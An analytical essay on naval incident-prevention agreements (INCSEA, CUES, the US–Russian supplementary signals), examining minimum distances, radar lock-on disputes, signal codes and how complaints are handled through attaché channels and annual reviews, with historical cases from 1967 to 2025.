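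CUES is clearer than INCSEA about aiming fire-control radar, which it lists alongside guns and torpedo tubes. INCSEA's list ends with "other weapons", and a radar is not a weapon, so an American or Russian officer who objects to its use has to argue that it was part of a simulated attack.

### Why there is no minimum distance

The Soviet negotiators wanted INCSEA to set fixed distances that ships and aircraft would have to keep from each other. The US Navy refused. According to Moss, the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, on the understanding that the two sides could return to the subject. The text therefore set up a committee to consider "the practical workability of concrete fixed distances". The committee was to meet within six months and report to the first annual review.

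The committee's first meeting led instead to the 1973 protocol on non-military ships, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The argument over distances was still going on in 2016, when Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet who then chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that the agreement specified neither "the distance of approach, nor the distance of departure". That April, two Russian attack aircraft had made repeated low passes over the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic.

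The official American position is that ships and aircraft should follow the Rules of the Road. The Americans also had a practical reason to dislike fixed minimum distances, since they wanted to keep watching Soviet ships at close range. The Soviets may have liked fixed distances because they had given new missile ships to inexperienced captains, and "no closer than 500 metres" would be easier to teach them than good judgement.

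A single minimum distance would suit some encounters much better than others. Two ships heading straight for each other at 20 knots each cover the last nautical mile between them in 90 seconds. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers it in about seven. To give a ship's crew the same 90 seconds, the pilot would have to stay 12.5 nautical miles away, too far to see much. Two ships steaming side by side at the same speed, however, might be safe at 300 metres. The committee's instructions reflected part of this problem, since they covered encounters between ships, between aircraft, and between ships and aircraft.

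CUES leaves the captain to judge what distance is safe. It specifies that distances are in nautical miles but gives no minimum. The captain should weigh the visibility, the traffic (including fishing boats), how well both ships can manoeuvre, the weather and nearby hazards, the reliability of the engines, the crew's training, and how well he understands the other ship's intentions. Most of these factors are ordinary good seamanship, but the last implies that two ships that have told each other their plans can safely pass closer than two that have not.

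A fixed limit can also be abused. Suppose the limit is one nautical mile and a destroyer steams towards a surveillance ship that has stopped. Once they are less than a mile apart, somebody has to decide which ship broke the rule. If the surveillance ship is always at fault, the destroyer can keep driving it away without touching it, which has much the same effect as shouldering. If fault depends on which ship was approaching the other, the limit needs its own rules on giving way, which ships already have in COLREGS. Captains also tend to treat a limit as permission to go right up to it. A captain 1.01 miles away can claim to be behaving properly even when the weather makes that distance dangerous.

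But a general standard leaves room for argument after every close call. In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer overtook the American destroyer Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait and crossed its bow at 150 yards. American officials called this unsafe, according to the U.S. Department of War. No clause in CUES defines 150 yards as too close, so the collision rule on overtaking supports a stronger objection.

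Aircraft have no equivalent rule, and encounters with them give crews far less time to work out what is happening. Numerical distance limits therefore make more sense for aircraft, and Moss's proposal covers only encounters involving at least one aircraft. He argues that radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure, that cameras make breaches easy to document, and that aircraft no longer need to come so close to gather intelligence. A known limit would also distinguish a pilot who crossed it from those who were merely curious.

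Measuring distance would still cause some trouble. In November 2017 a Russian fighter intercepted an American P-8A over the Black Sea. Moss gives the distance as 50 feet and adds that some reports put it at five. Both figures would break any limit two governments were likely to agree on, so they could condemn the pass without settling which figure was right. A dispute would be harder to settle if the limit were 500 metres and one crew reported 450 and the other 550.

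### Radar lock-on

Both crews can see how far apart they are, but a radar beam is invisible, so the crew it hits learns about it from a warning receiver.

A search radar sweeps its beam around, so a target's receiver picks up a short burst on each pass, with gaps in between. A fire-control radar keeps its beam on one target, so the receiver picks up a nearly steady signal. The frequency and pulse pattern may also differ from those of a search radar. The receiver compares the signal with a stored library of known radars and sounds an alarm if it matches a dangerous one.

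Many weapons need that steady beam. A gun's computer needs the target's position many times a second to predict where the target will be when the shell arrives. Some missiles steer towards the radar energy that bounces off the target, so the ship or aircraft that fired them has to keep the beam on the target until they hit. An attacker with weapons like these must lock on before he can hit anything, but a crew may also lock on only to frighten somebody. Until launch, the target's receiver may show the same thing in both cases.

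American sailors learn to take the signal seriously. *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a training scenario for the sailors who run the US Navy's fire-control radars, is set in a crisis, after Washington has suspended diplomatic relations with an imaginary "Nation Q". An aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles flies towards the fleet. When its radar switches from searching to tracking a single target, the officer in charge concludes that the aircraft has hostile intent and prepares to shoot it down. In that setting he is probably right. On a quiet patrol, when the two countries are at peace, the same switch is much more likely to mean that somebody is showing off.

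On 20 December 2018 a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft flew near the South Korean destroyer Gwanggaeto the Great, which was helping a North Korean fishing boat in the Sea of Japan. Japan's defence ministry said the destroyer had aimed its fire-control radar at the aircraft several times. The Japanese crew asked by radio what the ship was doing and got no answer.

South Korea denied that its ship had used the radar. Its defence ministry said the crew had pointed a camera at the aircraft, and that the camera was mounted with the fire-control antenna, so the antenna had turned without transmitting. It said the radio call had been too faint to make out. It also complained that the Japanese aircraft had come dangerously close, flying only about 150 metres above the sea. Japan replied that its crew had kept a safe distance.

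Both governments published videos, which could show the aircraft's height and the direction of the antenna but not whether the antenna was transmitting. The best evidence was in the Japanese receiver's raw recordings, but such recordings reveal a good deal about the receiver as well as the radar. Japan offered to compare them with South Korea's records of its own radar use, and South Korea refused. In January 2019 Japan released a sound clip made from the signals and ended the talks. South Korea said the clip could have come from anything.

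Japan and South Korea had nobody to appeal to under CUES, since the Western Pacific Naval Symposium "will not arbitrate disputes" between its members. They settled the matter in June 2024, when their defence ministers, Minoru Kihara and Shin Won-sik, met in Singapore. Neither government withdrew its account of what had happened, but they agreed that their navies would follow CUES, keep a safe distance from each other and communicate better. This answered the Japanese complaint about radar and the Korean complaint about low flying without requiring either side to admit fault. The settlement took almost five and a half years, even though both countries are close allies of the United States.

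On 6 December 2025, Japanese F-15 fighters southeast of Okinawa were monitoring aircraft from the Chinese carrier Liaoning. Japan's defence ministry said that Chinese J-15 fighters intermittently aimed their radar at the F-15s in two incidents, for about three minutes in the afternoon and about half an hour in the evening. Shinjiro Koizumi, the defence minister, called this dangerous and said it went beyond what safe flight required.

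China's navy replied that Japanese aircraft had repeatedly approached a training area it had announced beforehand and had endangered its pilots. The foreign ministry in Beijing added that carrier aircraft normally switch on their search radar during training. Chinese media then published a recording of a radio call to a Japanese destroyer about the exercise. Koizumi confirmed that the ship had received a call, but said the call left out important details and that China had not issued the usual warnings to pilots and shipping.

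Chinese officials had used a similar defence in 2013, when Japan accused a Chinese warship of locking on to a Japanese ship. They said the warship had only been using its ordinary radar. This defence is even harder to check with a fighter. A warship often has separate antennas for searching and aiming, so a photograph can at least show where the aiming antenna was pointing. A modern fighter generally uses one radar in its nose for both, and a camera outside cannot record which mode the pilot has selected.

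The length of the evening incident is a better clue. A pilot who meant to attack would have little reason to keep switching his radar on and off for half an hour, because each burst would alert the target and give it time to escape or shoot first. Intimidation, or prolonged tracking during a tense exercise, fits the Japanese account much better. But a Japanese pilot could use that clue only after many minutes, and he had to decide what to do in the first few seconds.

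## Signals: saying what a ship is about to do

A captain who trusts the other ship not to aim its guns at him may still not know which way it is about to turn. In 1974, two years after signing INCSEA, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted the supplementary signals to help ships tell each other what they were about to do. The signals are a table of coded messages about naval operations that crews use alongside the International Code of Signals. The U.S. Navy's 2008 version lists 53, from "I intend to pass you on your port side" to a warning that a submarine will surface nearby within half an hour. Crews can send them by flag, signal lamp, hand flags or radio.

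### How a message is built

A message opens with YV1, which means "the groups that follow are from the local code". This opening matters because the supplementary signals reuse letters from the International Code. In the International Code, ZL means that a signal was received but not understood, while ZL1 in the supplementary table means that it was understood. Dropping the final digit reverses the meaning, so the Navy tells its crews to answer supplementary signals only with ZL1 or, if they didn't understand, with ZL3.

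A group with a fixed meaning and often a number follows YV1. In the International Code, a letter before a number can show what the number measures, such as R for distance or C for course. The supplementary signals omit these letters, so the reader has to get the unit from the group itself.

| Signal | What the group means | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| RT9-6 | I shall cross behind you | At 600 metres (the number counts hundreds) |
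| UY1-120 | I am preparing to launch or recover aircraft | On a true course of 120 degrees |
| UY3-2 | I am preparing for gunnery exercises, please stay clear of the hazard | To the east of me |
| RU2-5 | I am beginning a turn to port | In about five minutes |

The directions are numbered clockwise from 1 for north-east to 8 for north, so 2 means east. The International Code gives distances in nautical miles. An officer who applied its rules to RT9-6 would therefore expect the other ship to pass 11 kilometres behind him instead of 600 metres.

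In both codes, signals stand for whole sentences. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *International Code of Signals* (2020), the American edition, explains that the modern code dropped the "vocabulary method" of earlier versions. The first version, published in 1857, contained 70,000 signals. A Russian officer can look up UY3 in Russian and an American can look it up in English, but they can only send messages that are in the table.

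Codes also save time. At the standard lamp speed of forty letters a minute, a sailor can flash YV1 UY3-2 in about ten seconds, while spelling out the same warning in English would take nearly three minutes.

### A gunnery exercise near a Russian aircraft

The Navy's instruction includes a script for using the signals by radio. In the script, an American warship is about to practise firing its guns to the east, and a Russian aircraft is in the area. The ship calls "Russian Aircraft" three times and identifies itself only as "U.S. Warship". The aircraft answers in the same way. The ship then sends "Uniform Yankee Three Tack Two", which is UY3-2 read aloud with "tack" for the dash. The aircraft replies "Zulu Lima One", or ZL1. The pilot now knows that the ship is about to fire and which side of it to avoid.

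The ship in the script never says "Yankee Victor One", although the Navy's own rules require crews to say it before every supplementary signal they send by radio. The omission would probably do little harm here, because UY by itself in the International Code also means that a ship is carrying out exercises and others should keep clear. But crews are likely to copy the example, and leaving out the prefix before ZL1 could cause real confusion.

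UY3-2 also leaves out when the firing will start, how long it will last and how far away the shells will land. The instruction allows the pilot to ask for these details in English. From the reply ZL1, the ship's crew learns only that the pilot thinks he has understood. A pilot who took the 2 to mean south would send the same reply. If he had to repeat the direction back, the crew could catch the mistake.

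Only 13 of the 53 signals are marked as suitable for voice messages to aircraft, whose crews can hardly read flags from the air. The marked signals include "I am testing my gun systems" but not "I am testing my missile systems", which is odd because a pilot has at least as much reason to worry about missiles. An American ship could still tell the pilot about a missile test in English.

### What the table covers

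| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| The ship's own movements | RT2: I will pass on your port side. RT7: I will approach your starboard side to a stated distance. |
| Hazards from its operations | UY1: aircraft. UY3: gunnery. UY6: refuelling or resupply at sea. RU8: a submarine about to surface. |
| Requests | MH1: please do not cross ahead of me. SL2: please give your course, speed and passing intention. |
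| Breakdowns and limits | PJ1: I cannot turn to starboard. PJ3: my steering has failed. QF1: I have stopped my engines. |
| Other duties | PS2: I am in hot pursuit. TX1: I am on fisheries patrol. |
| Acknowledgement | ZL1: understood. ZL2: do you understand? ZL3: received but not understood. |
| Drills | ZF1: I intend to practise these signals with you. ZF2: practice complete. |

Some of these signals would have been useful in the Sea of Japan in 1967. Sobolev, the Soviet captain who wanted photographs of an American escort, could have sent RT7-3 to announce that he would come within 300 metres on its starboard side, though the table has no signal for explaining that he only wanted pictures. McClaren would still have had orders to keep him away, but he would have known how close Sobolev meant to come.

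The hazard signals also make INCSEA's rules easier to follow. A captain who has to keep clear of a carrier may not know that it is about to launch aircraft, or which way it will turn to do so. The carrier can signal both with UY1-120. A ship with a jammed rudder may steam straight at its neighbour, which can look a lot like ramming, so it can use PJ3 to report the fault.

The drill signals let the two navies practise signalling with each other. A ship that sent "I have a steering casualty" for practice could cause a real emergency manoeuvre, so it first sends ZF1 to announce a drill.

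### Operations and dangers, but no motives

Most of the signals in the table describe something that the other crew can soon check. After sending UY1-120, the carrier should settle on a course of 120 degrees and aircraft should start taking off or landing. If the carrier turns the other way, the captain who received the signal will notice within minutes. The table has no signal for "I have no hostile intentions", which an attacker could send as easily as anyone else.

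An attacker could still use an accurate signal as cover, and this matters most for weapons tests. Crews need to test their guns and missile systems at sea, and another crew can mistake the start of a test for preparation for an attack. UY10 ("I am testing my gun systems") and UY11, its equivalent for missiles, give the other crew an innocent explanation. A footnote to both signals reminds American crews that INCSEA's ban on aiming weapons at Russian ships and aircraft also applies during the test.

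The Russian captain can therefore check UY10 by looking at where the guns are pointing. If they are pointing at him, the American ship is breaking the agreement and he has good reason to doubt its explanation. An attacker who wanted to use UY10 as cover would have to keep his guns pointed elsewhere until the last moment, and would then lose time aiming them. UY11 is less reassuring on modern ships because many of them fire missiles straight up from hatches in the deck, so the other captain has no launcher to watch.

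Signal codes can express threats. SN in the International Code orders a ship to stop and ends "If you disobey I shall open fire on you". The International Maritime Organization issued this wording as a correction (IMO, 2022). The American edition of the code also prints a set of Russian warnings for foreign ships that break the rules in Russian waters. A Russian warship uses SNO to demand that the intruder leave immediately and to threaten force if it stays. The Russians warn a submerged submarine with two series of three explosions, which mean that it must surface within ten minutes or face attack.

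These threats are more useful to the receiver than a promise of peace, because he learns from each one how to avoid being fired on. He may still think the sender is bluffing, but he cannot reasonably claim he was not warned.

### CUES puts the radio first

American crews meeting Russian ships use flags or lamps first and keep the radio as a backup for poor visibility or when a collision is imminent. CUES makes radio the preferred method, with all voice messages in English unless the ships agree on another language. Radio is faster and works in fog. English makes sense for a code shared by 21 countries, but an officer who doesn't recognise a word on the radio has to ask for it again or guess, a problem that doesn't arise with flags.

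CUES is also stricter about names. According to the transcription in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0*, a ship should identify itself by its name, hull number or international call sign, and by its nationality. "U.S. Warship" is enough to identify a ship when only one is in sight, but in a group of four a Russian officer would have to work out which ship was calling.

Under CUES, a caller who doesn't know whom he is calling should say "unknown station" and add details such as position, course and speed. The Vincennes similarly called an "unknown aircraft" by course and speed in 1988, so a crew may still be unable to tell whether a call is for them. Including the position would help, provided the crew was listening.

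Each message has a standard order. The caller names the ship he is calling, says "this is" and his own call sign, and gives his message, using the code's Selected Signals Vocabulary where he can. He ends with "over" if he expects an answer and "out" if he doesn't. He puts "desig" before anything in ordinary words so that nobody tries to decode it.

gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*, which drew on a draft of the code that Reuters had obtained, described a list of English terms and a system of green, yellow and red flares for different situations. The navies did not release the final version at the time, but a naval official said the draft's terms were close to it. Zhao, a Chinese defence academic, gave delegates in Bali a similar outline a month after the vote. Zhao (2014), in *CUES and Its Significance to Maritime Safety*, listed signals, abbreviations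 and a communication procedure among the things that the code "prescribes", a strong word for something voluntary.

CUES gives clock times, such as 21:45, in Coordinated Universal Time. An American crew using the supplementary signals would instead tell a Russian ship "in about five minutes", and if decoding took a minute, the Russians would have to guess whether five minutes remained or four. Clock times avoid this problem. But CUES puts the letter T before a time to mean that an action starts then, and after it to mean that the action finishes then, so "T2130" and "2130T" could be easily confused over a noisy radio.

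The code also includes the delayed executive method, which makes several ships act at the same instant. The caller says "execute to follow", then gives the signal twice, for example "turn port 270". The ships decode it and wait. According to *Executive Method*, a US Navy training text, the caller then says "stand by, execute" and the ships act on the last word.

This is a good way to turn a formation, and it would work for two navies exercising together. It seems less suited to the unplanned meetings in the code's title, because neither captain can order the other to turn. They would first have to agree to manoeuvre together, and by then most of the danger has probably passed. The method also adds a risk, because a crew that missed "execute to follow" might turn too soon.

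The biggest weakness of the CUES communications plan is that nobody has to use it. After exchanging identities, captains "may elect" to share their positions and intentions, but they explicitly have no duty to share anything. A captain who gets no answer from a ship using CUES should therefore be slow to read anything into it, because the other captain may simply have chosen not to talk. The U.S. Navy's orders for meeting Russian ships are firmer, requiring American commanders to use the appropriate signals "to the maximum degree possible" to indicate how they intend to manoeuvre.

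### Practice, and the voyage of the Fort Worth

American ships in the western Pacific had been using CUES routinely for about three years before the navies approved it, according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet's *7th Fleet Ships Emphasize CUES Training* (2014). They must have been working from earlier drafts. After the vote, the fleet stepped up its training. On the destroyer Wayne E. Meyer, in the Yellow Sea, all the officers reviewed the code and rehearsed situations in which they might need it. One drill combined calls on VHF channel 16, which ships use to call each other, with five short whistle blasts, the signal for danger.

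As the whistle drill shows, crews have to remember several codes at once. Under COLREGS, a ship that doubts whether another is doing enough to avoid a collision sounds at least five short blasts. Under CUES, a ship that has lost its steering or engines should sound at least six. A crew that hears six blasts could therefore think either that the other ship doubts their actions or that it is disabled. The disabled ship should also hoist two black balls, or show two red lights at night, which would make its condition clear to anyone who could see them.

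The best-documented early use of the approved code came on 23 February 2015, when the Fort Worth, a small American warship built for coastal waters, met the Chinese frigate Hengshui in the South China Sea. The two ships used CUES to signal their manoeuvres. Dempsey (2015), in *USS Fort Worth Conducts CUES with Chinese Navy*, calls the meeting a "training opportunity". The Fort Worth had a new crew, on its first voyage in the region and four days out of Singapore. Its commander, Matt Kawas, said the crew had relied on months of training in San Diego.

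The ship met several more Chinese warships in May, during a week-long patrol near the disputed Spratly Islands. *USS Fort Worth completes South China Sea patrol* (Dempsey, 2015) reports that the ship used CUES each time, and quotes Kawas as saying that the code "helps clarify intentions and prevent miscommunication". Dempsey was a public affairs officer for the squadron, so these are the Navy's accounts of its own success.

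Admiral Michelle Howard, then the second-ranking officer in the US Navy, also called the code a success. But U.S. Pacific Command's *US Vice Chief of Naval Operations Urges Code for Unplanned Encounters* (2015) quotes her as saying that the Americans had "previously agreed with the Chinese, if we met at sea, to use CUES". The Fort Worth's voyage is therefore good evidence that crews with no shared first language can use the code when both navies want them to, but much weaker evidence about what happens when one navy doesn't.

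One of the May meetings was less friendly. On 11 May the frigate Yancheng followed the Fort Worth near the Spratlys, and a photograph released by the U.S. Pacific Fleet (2015) shows it close behind. According to *China-South China Sea*, from the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, the Fort Worth radioed a reminder that it was in international waters. The Yancheng ignored this and kept following until the American ship left the area. The same account says both ships kept to CUES.

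The Yancheng didn't break the code by ignoring the message, because the code doesn't require a reply. The Americans sent the message more to make a legal point about a disputed sea than for safety, and a Chinese officer who answered "understood" might have seemed to accept that point. He would have had less reason to ignore a warning that the Fort Worth was about to turn. Captains are more likely to get answers if they keep legal arguments out of their safety messages.

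An answer like ZL3 would have helped in the 2018 radar dispute, because it would have shown the Japanese crew that the South Korean destroyer's crew had heard something. Japan complained that the Chinese navy's radio call in December 2025 left out important details, and the same could be said of the American gunnery script.

### Wrong book, crowded channel

The U.S. and Russian navies share the supplementary signals, but ships from other countries may see them. The U.S. Navy allows its crews to use the signals in front of third parties unless the risk of confusing those ships outweighs the benefit of communicating with the Russians. YV1 reduces that risk by warning passing merchant officers that the flags do not have the meanings in their own signal book. The American edition of the International Code prints the US–Russian table as an appendix, so an officer who carries that edition could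 look them up. CUES has a similar problem with civilian patrol ships. Ton (2017) points out in *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement craft. Their crews may never have studied the naval vocabulary.

YV1 announces a local code without specifying which one. Several American allies have their own incidents agreements with Russia, with similar tables of signals, but the U.S. Navy warns that it has no assurance that their tables are identical to its own. A Russian officer facing an American destroyer and a British frigate may have to check each ship's flag to know which table to use. If the tables give the same signal group different meanings, he could misread a correctly coded message.

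Even the two American versions of the US–Russian table differ, so at most one can match the copy on a Russian bridge. In the Navy's 2008 instruction, QS6 means that a ship is proceeding on a stated course. In the public table, which the Navy reviewed in 2020, it means that the ship is proceeding to an anchorage on that course, so a reader would expect it to slow down and stop. The public table also lacks ZL3, the supplementary signal for saying that a received signal was not understood. The later table may reflect changes that the two navies agreed on, but some of the differences look more like copying errors.

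Other regions have their own books. The navies of the Indian Ocean Naval Symposium (IONS) have a tactical publication for basic exercises and operations together, which they are supposed to keep separate from other countries' tactical books. A warship sailing from the Pacific to the Gulf could need CUES for half the voyage and different terms for the rest. The IONS book leaves the International Code of Signals in force, so crews can fall back on it.

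Ships using either CUES or the US–Russian signals normally make their first VHF radio call to another ship on channel 16, which merchant ships also use for distress calls. In October 2026, during an American blockade of Iranian ports, Iran complained to the International Maritime Organization that US forces were misusing the channel. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Lodges IMO Protest Over US Use of Channel 16* reports the claim that Americans had threatened and insulted Iranian sailors in Persian and urged some to abandon their ships. It also notes that the letter did not mention Iran's own attacks on shipping.

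Iran is a party to the conflict, and its account is one-sided. But if the complaint is even partly true, it matters for signaling as well as for the sailors, because a merchant crew used to hearing threats on channel 16 may turn the volume down and miss a call meant to keep them safe.

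## Advance notice, complaints and the annual review

A flag hoist about gunnery gives a nearby crew a few minutes to get clear, and a ship over the horizon won't see it. INCSEA also requires each side to announce, normally three to five days ahead, any planned activity that might "represent a danger to navigation or to aircraft in flight" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). The navies use the ordinary radio warnings to shipping, so merchant ships and fishing boats receive the notice too.

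A notice sent days earlier can also give the area and hours of firing, details that signals such as UY3-2 leave out. If a missile then rises from that area during those hours, a commander who sees it on radar already has an innocent explanation. An attacker could announce an exercise as cover, but that would tell the target where and when to look.

The duty doesn't cover interceptions and surveillance, which nobody announces and which caused much of the trouble between the two navies. But its fixed notice period gives officers something definite to check. In December 2025, China said it had announced the Liaoning's training area, and Japan said China had not issued the usual warnings. With an agreed deadline and type of broadcast, China and Japan could have settled that part of the quarrel by looking up a record.

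### From the ship to the conference table

The U.S. Navy has standing orders for handling complaints about incidents such as the low passes Russian aircraft made over the destroyer Donald Cook on 12 April 2016.

The ship reports promptly by message, without waiting to collect photographs. The message gives the position, course and speed of each unit, the bearing and range between them, and any signals they exchanged. The fleet commander adds an initial evaluation. The head of the US Navy can then take the matter up with the Russian naval attaché, who represents the Russian navy at the embassy in Washington. Russia sends its complaints through the American attaché in Moscow.

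The Navy tells its officers that these talks "are not diplomatic protests and should not be characterized as such". The government makes protests through diplomats. A protest pushes the other government to defend its pilots or admit that they were wrong, while a navy that hears a complaint from fellow officers can tell the pilots to stop without admitting anything. The Donald Cook dispute soon went beyond the two navies. Within two days John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said publicly that the destroyer could have shot the aircraft down under its rules of engagement, and the Russian defence ministry said its pilots had followed every safety rule.

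Meanwhile the ship has 15 working days to send a detailed written report up the chain of command. For an incident on 12 April 2016, the deadline was 3 May. The Navy's orders list the kinds of evidence that have persuaded the Russians before, and clear video is "by far the most convincing". The picture should include part of the photographer's own ship to show how near a jet came, so close-ups taken for intelligence purposes are of limited use. A visible wake also helps because it shows which ship turned. In 1967 a photograph of the wakes might have settled whether the second Soviet destroyer swung across the Walker's path.

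A written chronology and a set of charts accompany the video. The chronology lists each signal and whether the other side acknowledged it, and the charts reconstruct the tracks of both units. If the new account differs from the first message, the ship's crew has to explain the discrepancy. The Navy does not normally classify the details of an incident, so its delegates can show the Russians most of this material. That makes a close pass much easier to argue about than a radar lock-on, where the best evidence may be a recording that a navy would rather keep secret.

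Accusations against Americans go through much the same process. When the Russians allege a violation, the units involved must report and the fleet commander must write a detailed evaluation. Both sets of files then go to the annual review, and the fleets keep their documentation until they hear the result.

The 2016 review took place in Moscow on 8 June, eight weeks after the low passes, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. The Russian defence ministry said the delegations had discussed the actions of ship and aircraft crews, TASS reported. The review has no judge and imposes no penalties, so a complaint succeeds only if the other navy chooses to change how its crews behave. The Americans had evidently not got what they wanted on low passes, because another Su-24 passed close to the destroyer Porter the following February.

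### Why the reviews kept happening

In a review of Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, McKinney (2019) says Winkler thinks the attaché channel and the annual reviews were essential to the agreement's survival. Smith, a retired American admiral, makes a similar point about how the agreement began. He says in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs ran the talks and kept them out of the political limelight.

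Handling complaints at an annual meeting between the navies should work for several reasons. Naval officers can discuss a near miss as a question of shiphandling, which is hard for a foreign ministry. Because the agreement requires a meeting every year, neither side has to ask for one, so attending is not a concession. Each navy also has complaints to raise and would lose the chance to do so if it cancelled.

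Personal trust also helped. In *Trust Began with a Lie*, Winkler describes the first review, held in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel had told the American delegation not to fish for secrets, and to admit to themselves "that the Russians could be right". An airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered ham and eggs, and for the rest of the visit told people what an honest man Weinel was. The two delegations later agreed the protocol protecting non-military ships.

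Relations were good in 1973, which made it easy to keep meeting. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 put much more strain on the arrangement.

### The Harlan County, 1980

In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent the Harlan County, a tank landing ship, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six violations of INCSEA by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April. Winkler, in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, says Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April, so complaining to the attaché did not stop the incidents right away.

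The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it. Civilian officials in the Pentagon had already thought about delaying it or moving it to neutral Vienna because of Afghanistan. On 29 April Vice Admiral Foley recommended that the officials approve a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one.

A legal adviser named Cifrino talked them out of postponing the review. He argued that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and insist on renegotiating the whole agreement. He also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, which was what the Navy needed. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow, discussing the Harlan County.

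This supports part of Winkler's explanation. The review went ahead despite an invasion, but only because a lawyer concluded that the parties were obliged to meet. The admirals were among those ready to postpone it. If the navies had merely been in the habit of meeting, Cifrino would have had a much weaker case.

Washington also showed its displeasure by cutting back on the entertainment. The Americans refused the lavish outings outside Moscow that normally surrounded the talks. Their hosts were hurt, and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The visiting Soviets had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the Americans took them to the Smithsonian and a home-improvement shop in Virginia. The complaints procedure still continued, and the talks of 1981 to 1983 were cordial.

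John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He also said that the Soviets had complained about how American fighters joined up with their bombers, and that the US Navy had changed its procedures. The second claim is more convincing, because Lehman could know what his own pilots had changed and had little to gain by admitting that the Soviets had a point.

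### The search for Flight 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 west of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. American and Japanese ships searched for the wreckage, and the Soviet Navy tried to obstruct them. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called the episode "a very severe challenge to the agreement".

The United States complained through the INCSEA channel. Foley, who had been willing to postpone the 1980 review, now commanded the Pacific Fleet. By his account, the Americans told the Soviets that "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and the Soviets stopped. Kurth found the Soviet delegates very conciliatory at the 1984 review and thought they did everything they could to restore confidence.

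This is better evidence than the Harlan County case, since the harassment reportedly stopped after the complaint, at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. But the Soviets may have had another reason to ease off. Documents the Russian government released in the early 1990s showed that Soviet divers had secretly found the wreck and its flight recorders that autumn. Obstructing the American search mattered less once they had the recorders. The complaint did not get Moscow to admit what its divers had found.

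Both stories also come from Americans, most of them naval officers who had run the channel and were proud of it. McKinney points out that Winkler interviewed or wrote to nearly every important American participant but used almost no Russian sources. So it is hard to know whether Soviet officers changed their conduct because they accepted the complaints, because they valued their standing with the US Navy, or because Moscow had given other orders.

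In McKinney's best example, the complaint came from the Soviet side. Early in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage close to the Crimean coast. At that summer's review a Soviet admiral called such operations "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the American delegate, agreed and recommended to Washington "that we back off". The United States stopped the operations after a wider understanding between the two governments in September 1989. Mustin's recommendation was at most one cause of that, but the review had served its purpose, because an American admiral had listened to a Soviet complaint and taken it to Washington.

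### Rules without a hearing, and hearings without rules

Unlike INCSEA, CUES gives a pair of navies no attaché channel and no annual hearing. Naval officers told reporters in 2014 that the code was only a "rules of the road" manual and was not meant to resolve territorial disputes, according to Marine Link's *Maritime Code Accord Could Solve Pacific Conflicts* (2014). The symposium behind it declines to arbitrate, as Japan and South Korea found after the 2018 radar dispute. Under INCSEA, an unresolved complaint should wait at most a year before the two navies have to meet, though they may still disagree.

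The United States and China began with consultation rather than rules of conduct. In January 1998 they signed the MMCA, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists as an agreement "on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety". It provides for annual meetings, working groups and special meetings. It does not ban aiming weapons or simulating attacks, or set rules for how pilots should behave near each other's aircraft.

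Three years later, on 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. American officials said the fighter had made several close passes and then flown into the EP-3, which was flying slowly and steadily. Chinese officials said the EP-3 had suddenly turned into the fighter.

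Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, said afterwards that Chinese fighters had come within thirty feet of American planes several times in the months before, and that the US had already protested in December 2000. In its complaints to China, the US could appeal only to general principles. If INCSEA had applied, the US Navy could have complained that the pilots were breaking a specific promise to use the greatest caution near its aircraft.

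China and the United States lacked agreed distances and signals, but their more basic disagreement was over whether the surveillance should happen at all. INCSEA assumes that each navy will watch the other and regulates how. China objected to any American surveillance flights near its coast, so in Beijing's view the EP-3s should prevent collisions by staying away. At a special MMCA meeting in Guam that September, the two sides could talk about safety, but they had never agreed on what the flights were allowed to do. A rule on safe interception would have given them a narrower question to argue about. It might not have saved Wang, since Russian pilots have made similar passes with INCSEA in force.

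### Where the talks stand

The United States and China added rules of behaviour for encounters in 2014, so their talks now have a text to work from, but the talks have proved fragile. In August 2022 China cancelled the MMCA meetings to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The meetings resumed in April 2024, after the two presidents had agreed to restore military contacts. In 1980 Washington had made a political point with much less disruption by turning down the lavish outings but keeping the meeting.

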